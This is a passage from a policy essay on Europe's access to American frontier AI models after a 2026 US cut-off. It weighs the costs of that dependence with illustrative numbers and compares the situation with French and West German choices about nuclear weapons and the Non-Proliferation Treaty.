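The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, to coordinate with the US government on safety standards and the release of future models, and to report malicious activity. It also offered the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune,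 2026). None of these conditions gave European governments any say, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Evian and the trusted partners

Macron hosted the G7 leaders at Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, within days of the order. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed an exemption with American officials, mainly Lutnick. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use restricted American models, according to diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The partners could be countries or companies. A country with guaranteed access could decide which of its banks and hospitals to protect first, whereas Washington would make that choice if the partners were companies.

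Lutnick used the phrase in a different sense on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic at first restored the model only to organisations in the United States. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. A "trusted partner" programme for companies existed by September, but outsiders found it hard to understand, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

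No scheme for allied states appears to have followed. In October the administration had still not published its rules for frontier models, and it was unclear whether the rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

European bodies have instead gained access one at a time. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two then argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the American order made the talks harder. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September but could not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos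 5 after a 3-month delay*, which also lists NATO among Glasswing's roughly 200 members. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the EU's access depended on the supplier as well as on Washington.

Even Britain did not get version 5.1, although its AI Security Institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then at least a month had passed since Anthropic withheld version 5.1, and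 the administration had published no rule explaining the request or its withdrawal.

### Three European responses

Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the American order "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT. He said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He argued that nobody would buy American models if they feared that Washington could cut off access at any moment. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

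Von der Leyen was milder. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and said that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best ones. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to Japan Today. She presented Europe as a partner worth supplying and did not threaten to build a substitute. But the Commission would not relax its rules in exchange for access. On 1 July, a Commission spokesman welcomed further talks with Anthropic about Mythos and also said that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation".

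At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned that the American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other advanced fields, according to IO+. IO+ adds that many European institutions had already built the models into their research. Those institutions can't have got far, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic switched it off. Baptiste's warning is more convincing about the next cut-off, which could come after laboratories have spent years building their work around an American model.

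### A request for access, not a limit

Baptiste complained about losing access to the models, and neither Macron nor von der Leyen is reported to have asked Washington to limit what American companies could build. Macron did urge rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and wanted their security agencies to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman made one of the most specific requests for shared rules, asking for an international forum to set testing standards. In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

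European leaders had practical reasons to put access first. Mythos can help attackers as well as defenders, and in June no European bank had been able to use it to check its own systems. Nobody at Evian had offered these leaders a limit on American development, so their request for access is weak evidence that they would refuse one, but it is better evidence of their priorities. Anthropic had switched off its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect paused their use worldwide. A government that considered these models too dangerous for anyone could have proposed keeping them off while experts agreed on safeguards. Macron instead wanted them switched back on and shared more widely.

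### The Vassal's Wager

The researchers who proposed the agreement among middle powers call a larger version of the choice Europe faced at Evian the "Vassal's Wager". They consider a state that cannot build superintelligence before the superpowers do and cannot make them stop. If one superpower succeeds, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state can resist it. The weaker state can therefore ally itself with the likely winner and hope it respects the weaker state's sovereignty afterwards.

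The wager succeeds only if the superpower keeps control of its own AI and still respects its ally once it no longer needs one. The weaker state has little influence over either. The researchers conclude that most middle powers would do better to work together to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

The June order gives this argument some support. The United States still needed European customers, military bases and chip-making machines, yet it cut Europe off without warning. It would have even less reason to consult an ally after gaining a decisive advantage. France declined to depend on the United States in a comparable way in 1963, when it refused American missiles.

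But the evidence from June is limited, because Washington was reacting to a security scare, applied its order to every foreign country alike, and backed down quickly. Western European states have also relied on American military protection since 1949 while keeping most of their freedom to disagree with Washington. The argument is much weaker for a government that doubts that superintelligence is near or that it would give one state a decisive advantage. Such a government could see dependence on American AI as an ordinary supply risk, like dependence on imported gas. The researchers' alternative also has a drawback, since coalition members would have to restrict trade with a superpower that refused to join.

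### Weighing access against a weaker model

A government that treats the problem as a supply risk can put the choice in a simple inequality. Relying on American models is better if:

value of access × probability that it lasts > value of its own model − cost of that model

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the inequality works. Suppose that a year's use of the best American model is worth 100 to Europe, and that a weaker European model is worth 80 and costs 10 a year to maintain. Before June, European governments think it 80% likely that the United States is a reliable supplier, with a 2% chance of cutting access in any year. They think it 20% likely that it is an unreliable one, with a 40% chance. The probability that access lasts the year is then:

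0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90

After a cut-off, they should think again about which kind of supplier they have, because an unreliable one is much more likely to have caused it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the United States is reliable falls from 80% to:

(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40) ≈ 0.17

The probability that access lasts the following year falls to about 0.66, which reverses the answer.

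| Illustrative values | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that it lasts the year | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Expected value of access | 90 | 66 |
| Value of own model minus its cost | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Better choice | American access | Own model |

The reversal depends on Europe having a fairly good model of its own. If the European model were worth only 60 and cost 20, building it would yield 40, and American access would still be the better choice after the cut-off. Mistral is far behind, so these numbers may be closer to the truth.

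The inequality also assumes that access is worth nothing once it ends, which overstates the damage done in June. Users could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and the interruption lasted about 5% of a year. If the fallback were worth 50, the expected value of relying on American models after the cut-off would be 66 + 0.34 × 50 = 83, which is again higher than the value of building one's own. But a broader order could also remove the fallback, and even a short interruption would be harmful during a major cyber attack.

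Europe can also use American models while keeping a weaker one of its own, such as Mistral's, as insurance. If there is no other fallback, this is worthwhile when the chance of losing access, multiplied by the value of the European model, exceeds that model's cost. In the first example, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 80 = 8 before the cut-off, slightly less than the cost of 10, and 0.34 × 80 ≈ 27 afterwards. At Evian, Macron pleaded for access and promised French funding, which makes sense on this reasoning.

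A tiered regime that banned new European frontier models would weaken this insurance. It might also make access to American models less secure, since the United States could cut it off without driving Europeans to a competitive model of their own.

### What could make the promise credible

A treaty could require the United States to give notice before withdrawing access, state its reasons and submit disputes to a joint panel. Even three months' notice would have let ENISA and European companies prepare for the June cut-off. But Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave for the June order, and no panel could force an American company to turn a model back on against its government's orders. The Senate would also normally have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, while a president can usually abandon a less formal agreement. European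 states had little luck using other agreements to secure access. In late June the EU and several of its governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models.

Holding a copy of the weights in Europe would give better protection, because the model would keep running whatever the United States decided. The United States would be reluctant to agree, because it could not recall the copy if relations worsened, and spies would have one more copy to steal. Engineers could lock the copy inside hardware that needs regular American permission to run, but then the United States could cut Europe off again. The copy would also become outdated quickly, so Europe would need a right to future versions. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after its release, when version 5.1 already existed.

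Macron and von der Leyen both appealed to mutual dependence, which needs no treaty. American companies want European customers, and the US government wants to help them. In November it was preparing to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions" and support their sales abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. Repeated cut-offs would undermine that effort.

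The June order counts against this argument, however. The government issued it despite the prospect of commercial damage to a company valued at more than $900 billion, which had filed to sell shares to the public only weeks earlier. That damage may have helped to end the order within three weeks, so mutual dependence seems more likely to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. European retaliation would also be slow. Halting exports of Dutch chip-making machines would limit future American chips but leave existing data centres running, whereas Washington can withdraw a model in an evening.

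A combination would probably work best. A treaty could require notice, a secure copy could cover emergencies such as protecting hospitals and power grids, and Europe's importance as a market could discourage Washington from breaking the agreement. Europe would still be the junior partner, but the terms would be harder to change.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Europe was not part of the announcement, which followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The same day, a British official confirmed that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

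European governments were asking for something broader. A dialogue between two powers does not give Europe a seat, but the institution suggested in the Call for Control or the international organisation that Macron wanted could give it one. The Call came four days before the announcement, so it cannot have been a reply to it.

The dialogue could affect trusted-partner access because the United States and China might eventually agree on who may use the most dangerous models. The United States could then restrict European access as part of the bargain, even if Europe had done nothing to lose Washington's trust. Lutnick, whom European delegates had lobbied at Evian for an exemption, was due to accompany Trump to China in November.

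## France and the nuclear order since 1958

France and the United States have argued before about access to a dangerous technology. In the 1960s the United States refused to help France build nuclear weapons and withheld computers that French weapons designers wanted. France built the weapons anyway. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covered France. It joined in 1992 and now defends the treaty against states that want to ban nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI is imperfect because France already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was drafted, and it has no AI model of similar standing.

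### The Polaris offer

In 1958 Congress allowed the American government to share nuclear weapon designs with an ally, but only if the ally had already made "substantial progress" of its own. Britain met this condition, but France did not. President Dwight Eisenhower was willing to share the technology with France, but the law prevented him, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a guide to declassified documents. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power that June, proposed in September that the United States, Britain and France jointly direct Western strategy, including decisions on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower turned him down. France tested its first device in the Sahara in February 1960.

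In December 1962 President John F. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Britain would build its own submarines and warheads, and would assign the force to NATO except when supreme national interests were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms. De Gaulle refused them at a press conference on 14 January 1963, saying the missiles would be useless to France because it had neither submarines to launch them nor thermonuclear warheads (hydrogen bombs) to put on them. He added that placing the force under allied command would contradict the purpose of a national deterrent.

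Kennedy's offer was much more useful to Britain, which already had hydrogen bombs, than to France. An AI treaty that promised every member a copy of an American model could create the same problem, because a state without enough chips could not make much use of the copy.

De Gaulle's refusal of American Polaris missiles delayed France's submarine force. Britain's first Polaris submarine began patrolling in 1968, and France's first missile submarine followed in 1972. But France makes its own missiles, while Britain still relies on American ones.

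### The computer embargo and the Plan Calcul

Under Lyndon Johnson, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) required American agencies to withhold anything likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads and strategic missiles. It covered private companies' sales as well as government aid. It exempted forces assigned to NATO on much the same conditions Britain had accepted, so de Gaulle's refusal of Polaris also put France outside the exemption.

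Designing a hydrogen bomb requires calculating how materials behave during the explosion, and France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) wanted the fastest American computers to do this. According to *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a history from the French computing research institute Inria, the CEA was interested in machines that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964, but the US government refused an export licence in May 1965. Other accounts date the refusal to 1966.

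Before that refusal, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, considered two computer sales alongside a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*. He recommended supplying the uranium because a 1959 agreement covered it and France would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. He put off a decision on the computers, which no agreement between the governments covered. This difference gives some support to Europeans who want written guarantees of access to American AI models. But Rusk believed the uranium would make little difference to the French programme, so keeping the promise carried little risk.

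The embargo applied only to computers for weapons design. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, according to Inria. Control Data had supplied 32 computers to France, including seven from the 6000 series that the CEA had wanted. In an exchange of letters with the French finance minister, Michel Debré, the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, had ruled out exports of advanced computers for weapons design. He cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whose members also promised not to take part in other countries' tests. France had refused to sign the treaty, but it could still lose supplies from a country that had. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt later told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, that they saw little basis for Fowler's reading.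 An AI treaty could avoid such a dispute by explicitly prohibiting chip sales to non-members.

De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in 1966. The embargo was one reason. Another was that the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. The plan did little to replace the machines Washington had withheld. It concentrated on mid-range computers for business management, and its plans for a large scientific machine were very vague, according to Inria. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the programme's archives, concludes that the government wanted to create an ordinary industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

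In 1975 the French government merged CII, the company it had created, with the partly American-owned Honeywell Bull. By then France's weapons designers were trying to buy another American computer, Control Data's CDC 7600. The EU could repeat this experience if it responds to American restrictions by spending heavily on gigafactories but still has to buy the chips from Nvidia.

France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the embargo. Billaud, who took part in the project, blames some of the delay on French officials, who did not support the research until 1966, and recalls that a tip from a foreign source sped up the test. It is therefore hard to tell how much the embargo delayed the test. The tip also suggests that a limit on computing power may fail if the key ideas still spread.

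### Article IX(3) and the refusal of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT as co-chairs of a disarmament conference in Geneva, where France left its seat empty. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and France had first done so almost seven years before that date. The definition does not depend on how many weapons a state has, how advanced they are, or whether the state has signed the treaty.

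If the drafters had required a hydrogen bomb by the same date, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would have qualified, and France would have been excluded. China first tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and France did so eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The date also permanently keeps later nuclear powers out of the upper tier. India first tested a device in 1974, so it cannot qualify however large its arsenal becomes, and any of the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty can block an amendment.

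France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968. Its representative said that France would not sign but would behave exactly like the states that did. The French government argued that preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons was not disarmament, and de Gaulle suspected the two superpowers of trying to run the world between them.

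France lost little by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would have let it keep and improve its weapons, and nobody could take away its status as a nuclear-weapon state, which depended on a past explosion. As a non-member, it was also free to export nuclear equipment on its own terms. West Germany faced a much harder choice, because signing meant giving up the option of building a bomb.

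### American help in secret

President Richard Nixon reversed American policy after meeting French President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed this in a 1989 article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. The Wilson Center finds that the documents largely confirm his account, although they date the main decision to 1970, not to 1973 as his sources did.

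Nixon began with what his staff called "minimal aid". From 1971, American experts helped France make its existing missiles more reliable but did not help it develop new ones. French officials said this aid saved them time and money. In 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger for a warhead. French designers would explain what they were doing and the Americans would tell them if it was wrong. This would avoid directly handing over designs, which American law prohibited. Ullman reported that France received this guidance. The declassified documents confirm that Galley asked for it but do not show whether or when the White House approved it.

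Kissinger used the aid to influence France. In February 1975 he told the defence secretary that they should "dribble this out" to keep control and leverage, according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*, a collection of American diplomatic records. When France opposed American policy during and after the 1973 Middle East war, Washington held back new projects and slowed existing ones.

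France had therefore accepted help on terms that the United States could change. But it already had weapons it could use without American permission, so an interruption delayed improvements and left the deterrent intact. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted in 1975 that the French also wanted a cover story for the missile talks. France can apparently accept more dependence on the United States than it admits in public, as long as it controls the finished weapon. It might likewise accept American help with AI that left it in control of its own models.

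The computer dispute lasted longer. Kissinger had hinted that Washington would approve the CDC 7600, and France ordered one, but American agencies were still applying the 1964 policy. Some officials wanted to make the sale conditional on France signing the atmospheric test ban or cooperating more on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt replied that one computer was not enough leverage to secure either.

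In May 1976, Kissinger recommended the sale anyway in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal might slow the French programme but would not stop it, since the designers could try to combine several less powerful American computers they already had. He also hoped approval would encourage France to help tighten the rules on nuclear exports. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

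### From reluctant exporter to enforcer

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the following year to agree on common rules, and France took part even though it was outside the NPT. It was then planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and Kissinger objected. According to the Office of the Historian, the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied on 16 March 1976 that the sale complied with the principles agreed in London and that the campaign against French nuclear exports seemed "tendentious".

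France changed its policy within a year, announcing in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants until further notice. It then asked Pakistan to accept a modified process that would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew from the contract in 1978. The exporters' group, now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines the same year.

The timing is consistent with Kissinger's hope that a computer would secure French cooperation, but it does not prove that the computer did so. France was also under wider American pressure and had its own reasons to avoid helping another country build a bomb. It accepted limits on selling reprocessing technology but none on using it, and it kept reprocessing fuel at home.

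A similar compromise on AI might let Mistral train large models but not publish their weights. That would hurt Mistral more than losing the Pakistani contract hurt the French nuclear industry, because open weights are central to what Mistral sells.

President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the NPT, and it did so in August 1992. The Cold War had ended, inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and China had joined that March. France gave up very little by joining, because it kept its weapons and the treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. It also gained a vote in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely and made its distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other members permanent.

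France has since helped enforce the treaty's limits on other states. It has negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme since 2003, and in 2025 it joined Britain and Germany to trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

France is much less willing to accept rules that bind every state equally. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which UN members adopted in 2017, bans the weapons for every state that joins. France boycotted the negotiations and declared with the United States and Britain that they would never join. It argues that the ban ignores the security reasons for having nuclear weapons, could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty and will not remove a single warhead, since no nuclear-armed state has signed. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the treaty, so the EU is divided over it.

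France could make the same complaint about an AI agreement among middle powers, because such an agreement would also begin without the states that have the most to give up. The complaint would be less self-serving this time, since France would be giving something up itself.

### Forward deterrence in 2026

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. The NPT's promise of disarmament sets no limit on France's arsenal in the meantime. If leading AI states promised to slow down in return for other states' restraint, those states would be wise to ask for numerical limits and deadlines.

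Macron also introduced "forward deterrence", which involves European allies more closely in French nuclear strategy. They can take part in exercises and may temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). According to Mediafax's *Colaborare Franța-Finlanda în domeniul nuclear*, ten countries had joined by September: Germany, Britain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Denmark, Greece, Norway and Finland. Finland was the latest, joining on 14 September. Its nuclear steering group with France held its first meeting in Paris on 27 October, according to the Élysée's *La France et la Finlande ont tenu leur première réunion du groupe* (2026).

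The partners have no control over the weapons. The Straits Times' *Finland joins France’s nuclear deterrent initiative* (2026) notes that the French president alone decides whether to use them, whereas NATO has a shared Nuclear Planning Group. Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, notes that France will not share planning or execution either, and that Macron called a "rigid guarantee" imprudent. Finland's defence ministry said the arrangement creates no separate French nuclear umbrella, according to Qazinform's *Finland joins France’s push to strengthen Europe’s nuclear deterrence*. France does not ask its partners to pay for its weapons, and each partner can decide how far to take part. Finland does not intend to have nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime.

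Macron had offered his own allies consultation without a guarantee, yet three months after the speech he complained that Washington could cut Europeans off from American AI models at any moment. The two cases are arguably different, because a French president who used nuclear weapons for an ally would risk the destruction of France, while the United States takes no such risk by letting a European bank use Claude. Still, forward deterrence shows that when France has a capability others lack, it consults them but keeps the decision for itself.

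Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the offer as an update of de Gaulle's policy, meant partly to prevent proliferation. Allies with a larger stake in French deterrence have less reason to want their own nuclear weapons. The United States could take the same approach to AI by consulting European governments about its models, so that those governments feel less need to build competing ones.

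Macron also had to consider opinion at home. Before he spoke, parties on the left and right had criticised the idea of sharing nuclear decisions, according to Ifri. A president who wanted to put French frontier AI under joint European control might meet similar opposition, although AI lacks the deterrent's history as a symbol of independence.

### Three readings of the nuclear record

French officials have said a lot about access to AI and much less about which states should be allowed to build it. In his remarks on the American cut-off and on an international AI organisation, Macron did not propose a group of states entitled to frontier AI or a test for joining it. France's response to such a group can therefore only be inferred, and its nuclear record supports more than one prediction.

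**France may defend a tiered nuclear order when it is in the upper tier.** Its conduct since 1992 fits this reading well. So does a July 1972 meeting at which, according to the Wilson Center, Debré, by then defence minister, asked Kissinger for intelligence on Soviet missile defences and stressed that West Germany should get no nuclear aid. But this reading cannot explain why France spent 24 years outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which put it in the upper tier.

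**France may refuse any tier fixed before it qualifies.** It rejected the atmospheric test ban in 1963, when it still needed such tests, and continued them until 1974. It signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996, eight months after its last explosion, when it was preparing to rely on computer simulation. These decisions suggest that France accepts a limit once it has finished the work the limit would prevent. Its refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 is again the exception, because it had already qualified as a nuclear-weapon state.

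De Gaulle's distrust of the superpowers explains that refusal better than France's concern for its rank does. France had not helped to write the treaty and did not want to endorse an order that Washington and Moscow had designed. France could object on the same grounds to the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would initially leave the United States and China in charge.

**France's nuclear deterrent may let it accept less independence in other areas.** A country that can deter an invasion on its own can perhaps accept the risk of buying its computers abroad, as France did after the Plan Calcul failed. In the 1960s, however, the deterrent made France want more independence in computing, because its bomb designers needed computers. France could also rely less on its deterrent if advanced AI helped an enemy find French submarines or disrupt their communications. A French government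 that took this possibility seriously would have another reason to want frontier AI, or to want nobody to have it.

Of the three readings, the one that says the deterrent made France more accommodating has the weakest evidence. The other two are compatible, since France has usually resisted a limit while it was catching up and supported it afterwards. France is still catching up in AI, so it would probably reject a ceiling that stopped Mistral from growing, but it might accept one well above Mistral's present level, especially if it had a say in setting it.

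France could also promise to follow an AI treaty without signing it, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That promise was easy to keep, because the treaty mainly required nuclear-weapon states not to help others get the bomb. A promise to respect a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent Mistral from training its next large model, so other governments would have trouble believing it unless France also admitted inspectors.

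### Which rule would put France above the line

If the leading states created an upper tier for AI, France's place in it would depend on the qualifying rule. The rules in the table are hypothetical, and the results use the earlier estimates for Mistral.

| Rule for entering the upper tier | Result for France |
|---|---|
| A company based there has trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Qualifies, along with several other countries |
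| The same, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Uncertain, and depends on the cut-off date |
| The same, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Does not qualify |
| Its best model is within ten points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index | Does not qualify |
| It is one of the three countries with the best models | Probably qualifies, behind the United States and China |
| It hosts several gigawatts of AI computing power | Could qualify if foreign investors build what they have promised and foreign-owned sites count |
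| It has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council | Qualifies, with the United States, China, Russia and Britain |

The closest equivalent to Article IX(3) of the NPT is a rule under which a country qualifies if it has trained a model above a fixed amount of compute by a fixed date. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, moving the date by one year could decide whether France qualifies. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, probably took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so France would narrowly miss a cut-off of 1 January 2026. Large 4 might allow it to meet a cut-off a year later. The NPT's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could hurry to qualify. A future date would encourage France and others to train the largest model they could before it arrived.

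Proving that a state had qualified would also be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, but Mistral has not disclosed Large 4's training compute. A qualifying rule would give companies a reason to report more compute, whereas the AI Act gives those that want to avoid extra duties a reason to report less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

France would presumably prefer the Security Council rule, which does not depend on Mistral's performance. That rule would be hard to defend to Germany, India or Japan, and it would give Russia a place its AI industry does not justify. The United States and China might also see no need to include France. Leaving France out of the upper tier in 1968 would not have removed the French bomb, but today the United States could hold Mistral back by refusing to sell it chips.

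Even if France qualified, it might not be able to use the privilege. A nuclear-weapon state can maintain an old arsenal for decades and still deter an attack, but an AI developer has to keep training new models to stay near the frontier. France would need a steady supply of chips as well as permission to train, and Article IX(3) offers no model for guaranteeing that supply.

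## How West Germany and Euratom accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike France, West Germany and Italy had to decide whether to accept the lower tier of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their case is the closest precedent for what a tiered AI regime would require of Europe. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT*. Both countries eventually joined after winning several changes to the treaty.

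### Why West Germany and Italy objected

In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer renounced the development of nuclear weapons in West Germany as a condition of joining NATO and rearming, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). But he made that promise to Western allies, and it did not rule out sharing weapons built elsewhere. The NPT would close that option and give the Soviet Union a right to complain. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department briefing paper, traced all the German complaints to an unspoken reluctance to give up atomic weapons for all time while Moscow still opposed German reunification.

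Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister, wrote more bluntly in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967) that the treaty would reduce Germany to the object of a "super-cartel of the world powers" and end Europe's hopes of political union. Many Germans also resented that Washington had negotiated a draft with Moscow before consulting its allies. By March 1967, US-West German relations were perhaps at their lowest point of the Cold War, according to the archive's summary of Hughes's *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967).

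Other objections were commercial. Only states without nuclear weapons would have to accept inspections, and German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, worried that France would escape inspection and attract nuclear investment away from its neighbours. He also told American officials that Italy's constitution banned treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return, according to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018).

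The Australian *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968) reports that by August 1968 the Germans considered three conditions vital: the treaty must not weaken European nuclear cooperation, it must not hinder the peaceful use of atomic energy, and a united Europe must be able to have nuclear weapons.

### What they obtained

The United States conceded many points. Malin reported that German requests prompted most of the changes to the American draft in early 1967.

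The draft still had unlimited duration that April, although Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger reportedly wanted a limit of perhaps 15 years. In January 1968 the superpowers agreed that a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Soviet negotiators removed American wording that would have given each party an explicit right to leave at that point. West Germany had therefore secured a later decision on the treaty's duration without a guaranteed right to leave. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

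Article IV protected the right to civil nuclear technology. Italy wanted the treaty to assure supplies of nuclear fuel as well, but the chief American negotiator, William Foster, replied that Article IV's duty to cooperate already covered this. The right was broad in practice. American officials confirmed that states could enrich uranium and stockpile nuclear material under safeguards. In June 1975, less than two months after ratifying the NPT, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology.

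To protect trade secrets, the Germans wanted inspectors to follow nuclear material instead of examining whole factories. The treaty's preamble supports checks on the flow of material at "certain strategic points", such as the place where fuel enters or leaves a plant. American officials told Australia that any state could object to an inspector from a country that had not accepted safeguards itself. West Germany could presumably have used that right to keep Soviet inspectors out.

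The treaty does not mention European unity, but the United States gave its allies written interpretations under which a new federated European state could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. That state would have to control its own defence and all foreign policy relating to external security. A looser group of countries could not receive nuclear weapons. American negotiators had shown the interpretations to their Soviet counterparts, who did not comment. Rusk assured a leading German politician that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected them.

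The most difficult dispute concerned Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded in 1957. Its inspectors already checked civil nuclear material in all six countries. Soviet negotiators dismissed this as "self-inspection" and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the plants itself. In October 1967 Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, wrote to Rusk that his government had already dropped its demands for universal inspection and for a written rule against discrimination, and that it could go no further than letting the IAEA verify Euratom's work.

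Later that month the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons agreed on a common position. They insisted that inspections cover material, not facilities, and that the IAEA verify Euratom's checks under an agreement between the two organizations. They also wanted fuel supplies to continue during the talks, and no deadline that could weaken Euratom's position. They particularly feared a "guillotine", a clause that would bring in IAEA inspections automatically if the talks failed.

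The treaty's final text does not name Euratom, but Article III lets states conclude inspection agreements "either individually or together with other States". The U.S. Department of State's history records that both superpowers understood this to include Euratom. Leaving out the name let Moscow accept a role for Euratom that it had refused to write into the treaty.

The Europeans did not get equal inspection, but the United States and Britain voluntarily offered to open their civil plants to the IAEA as partial compensation. The American offer led to an agreement that took effect in December 1980, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

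### From signature to ratification

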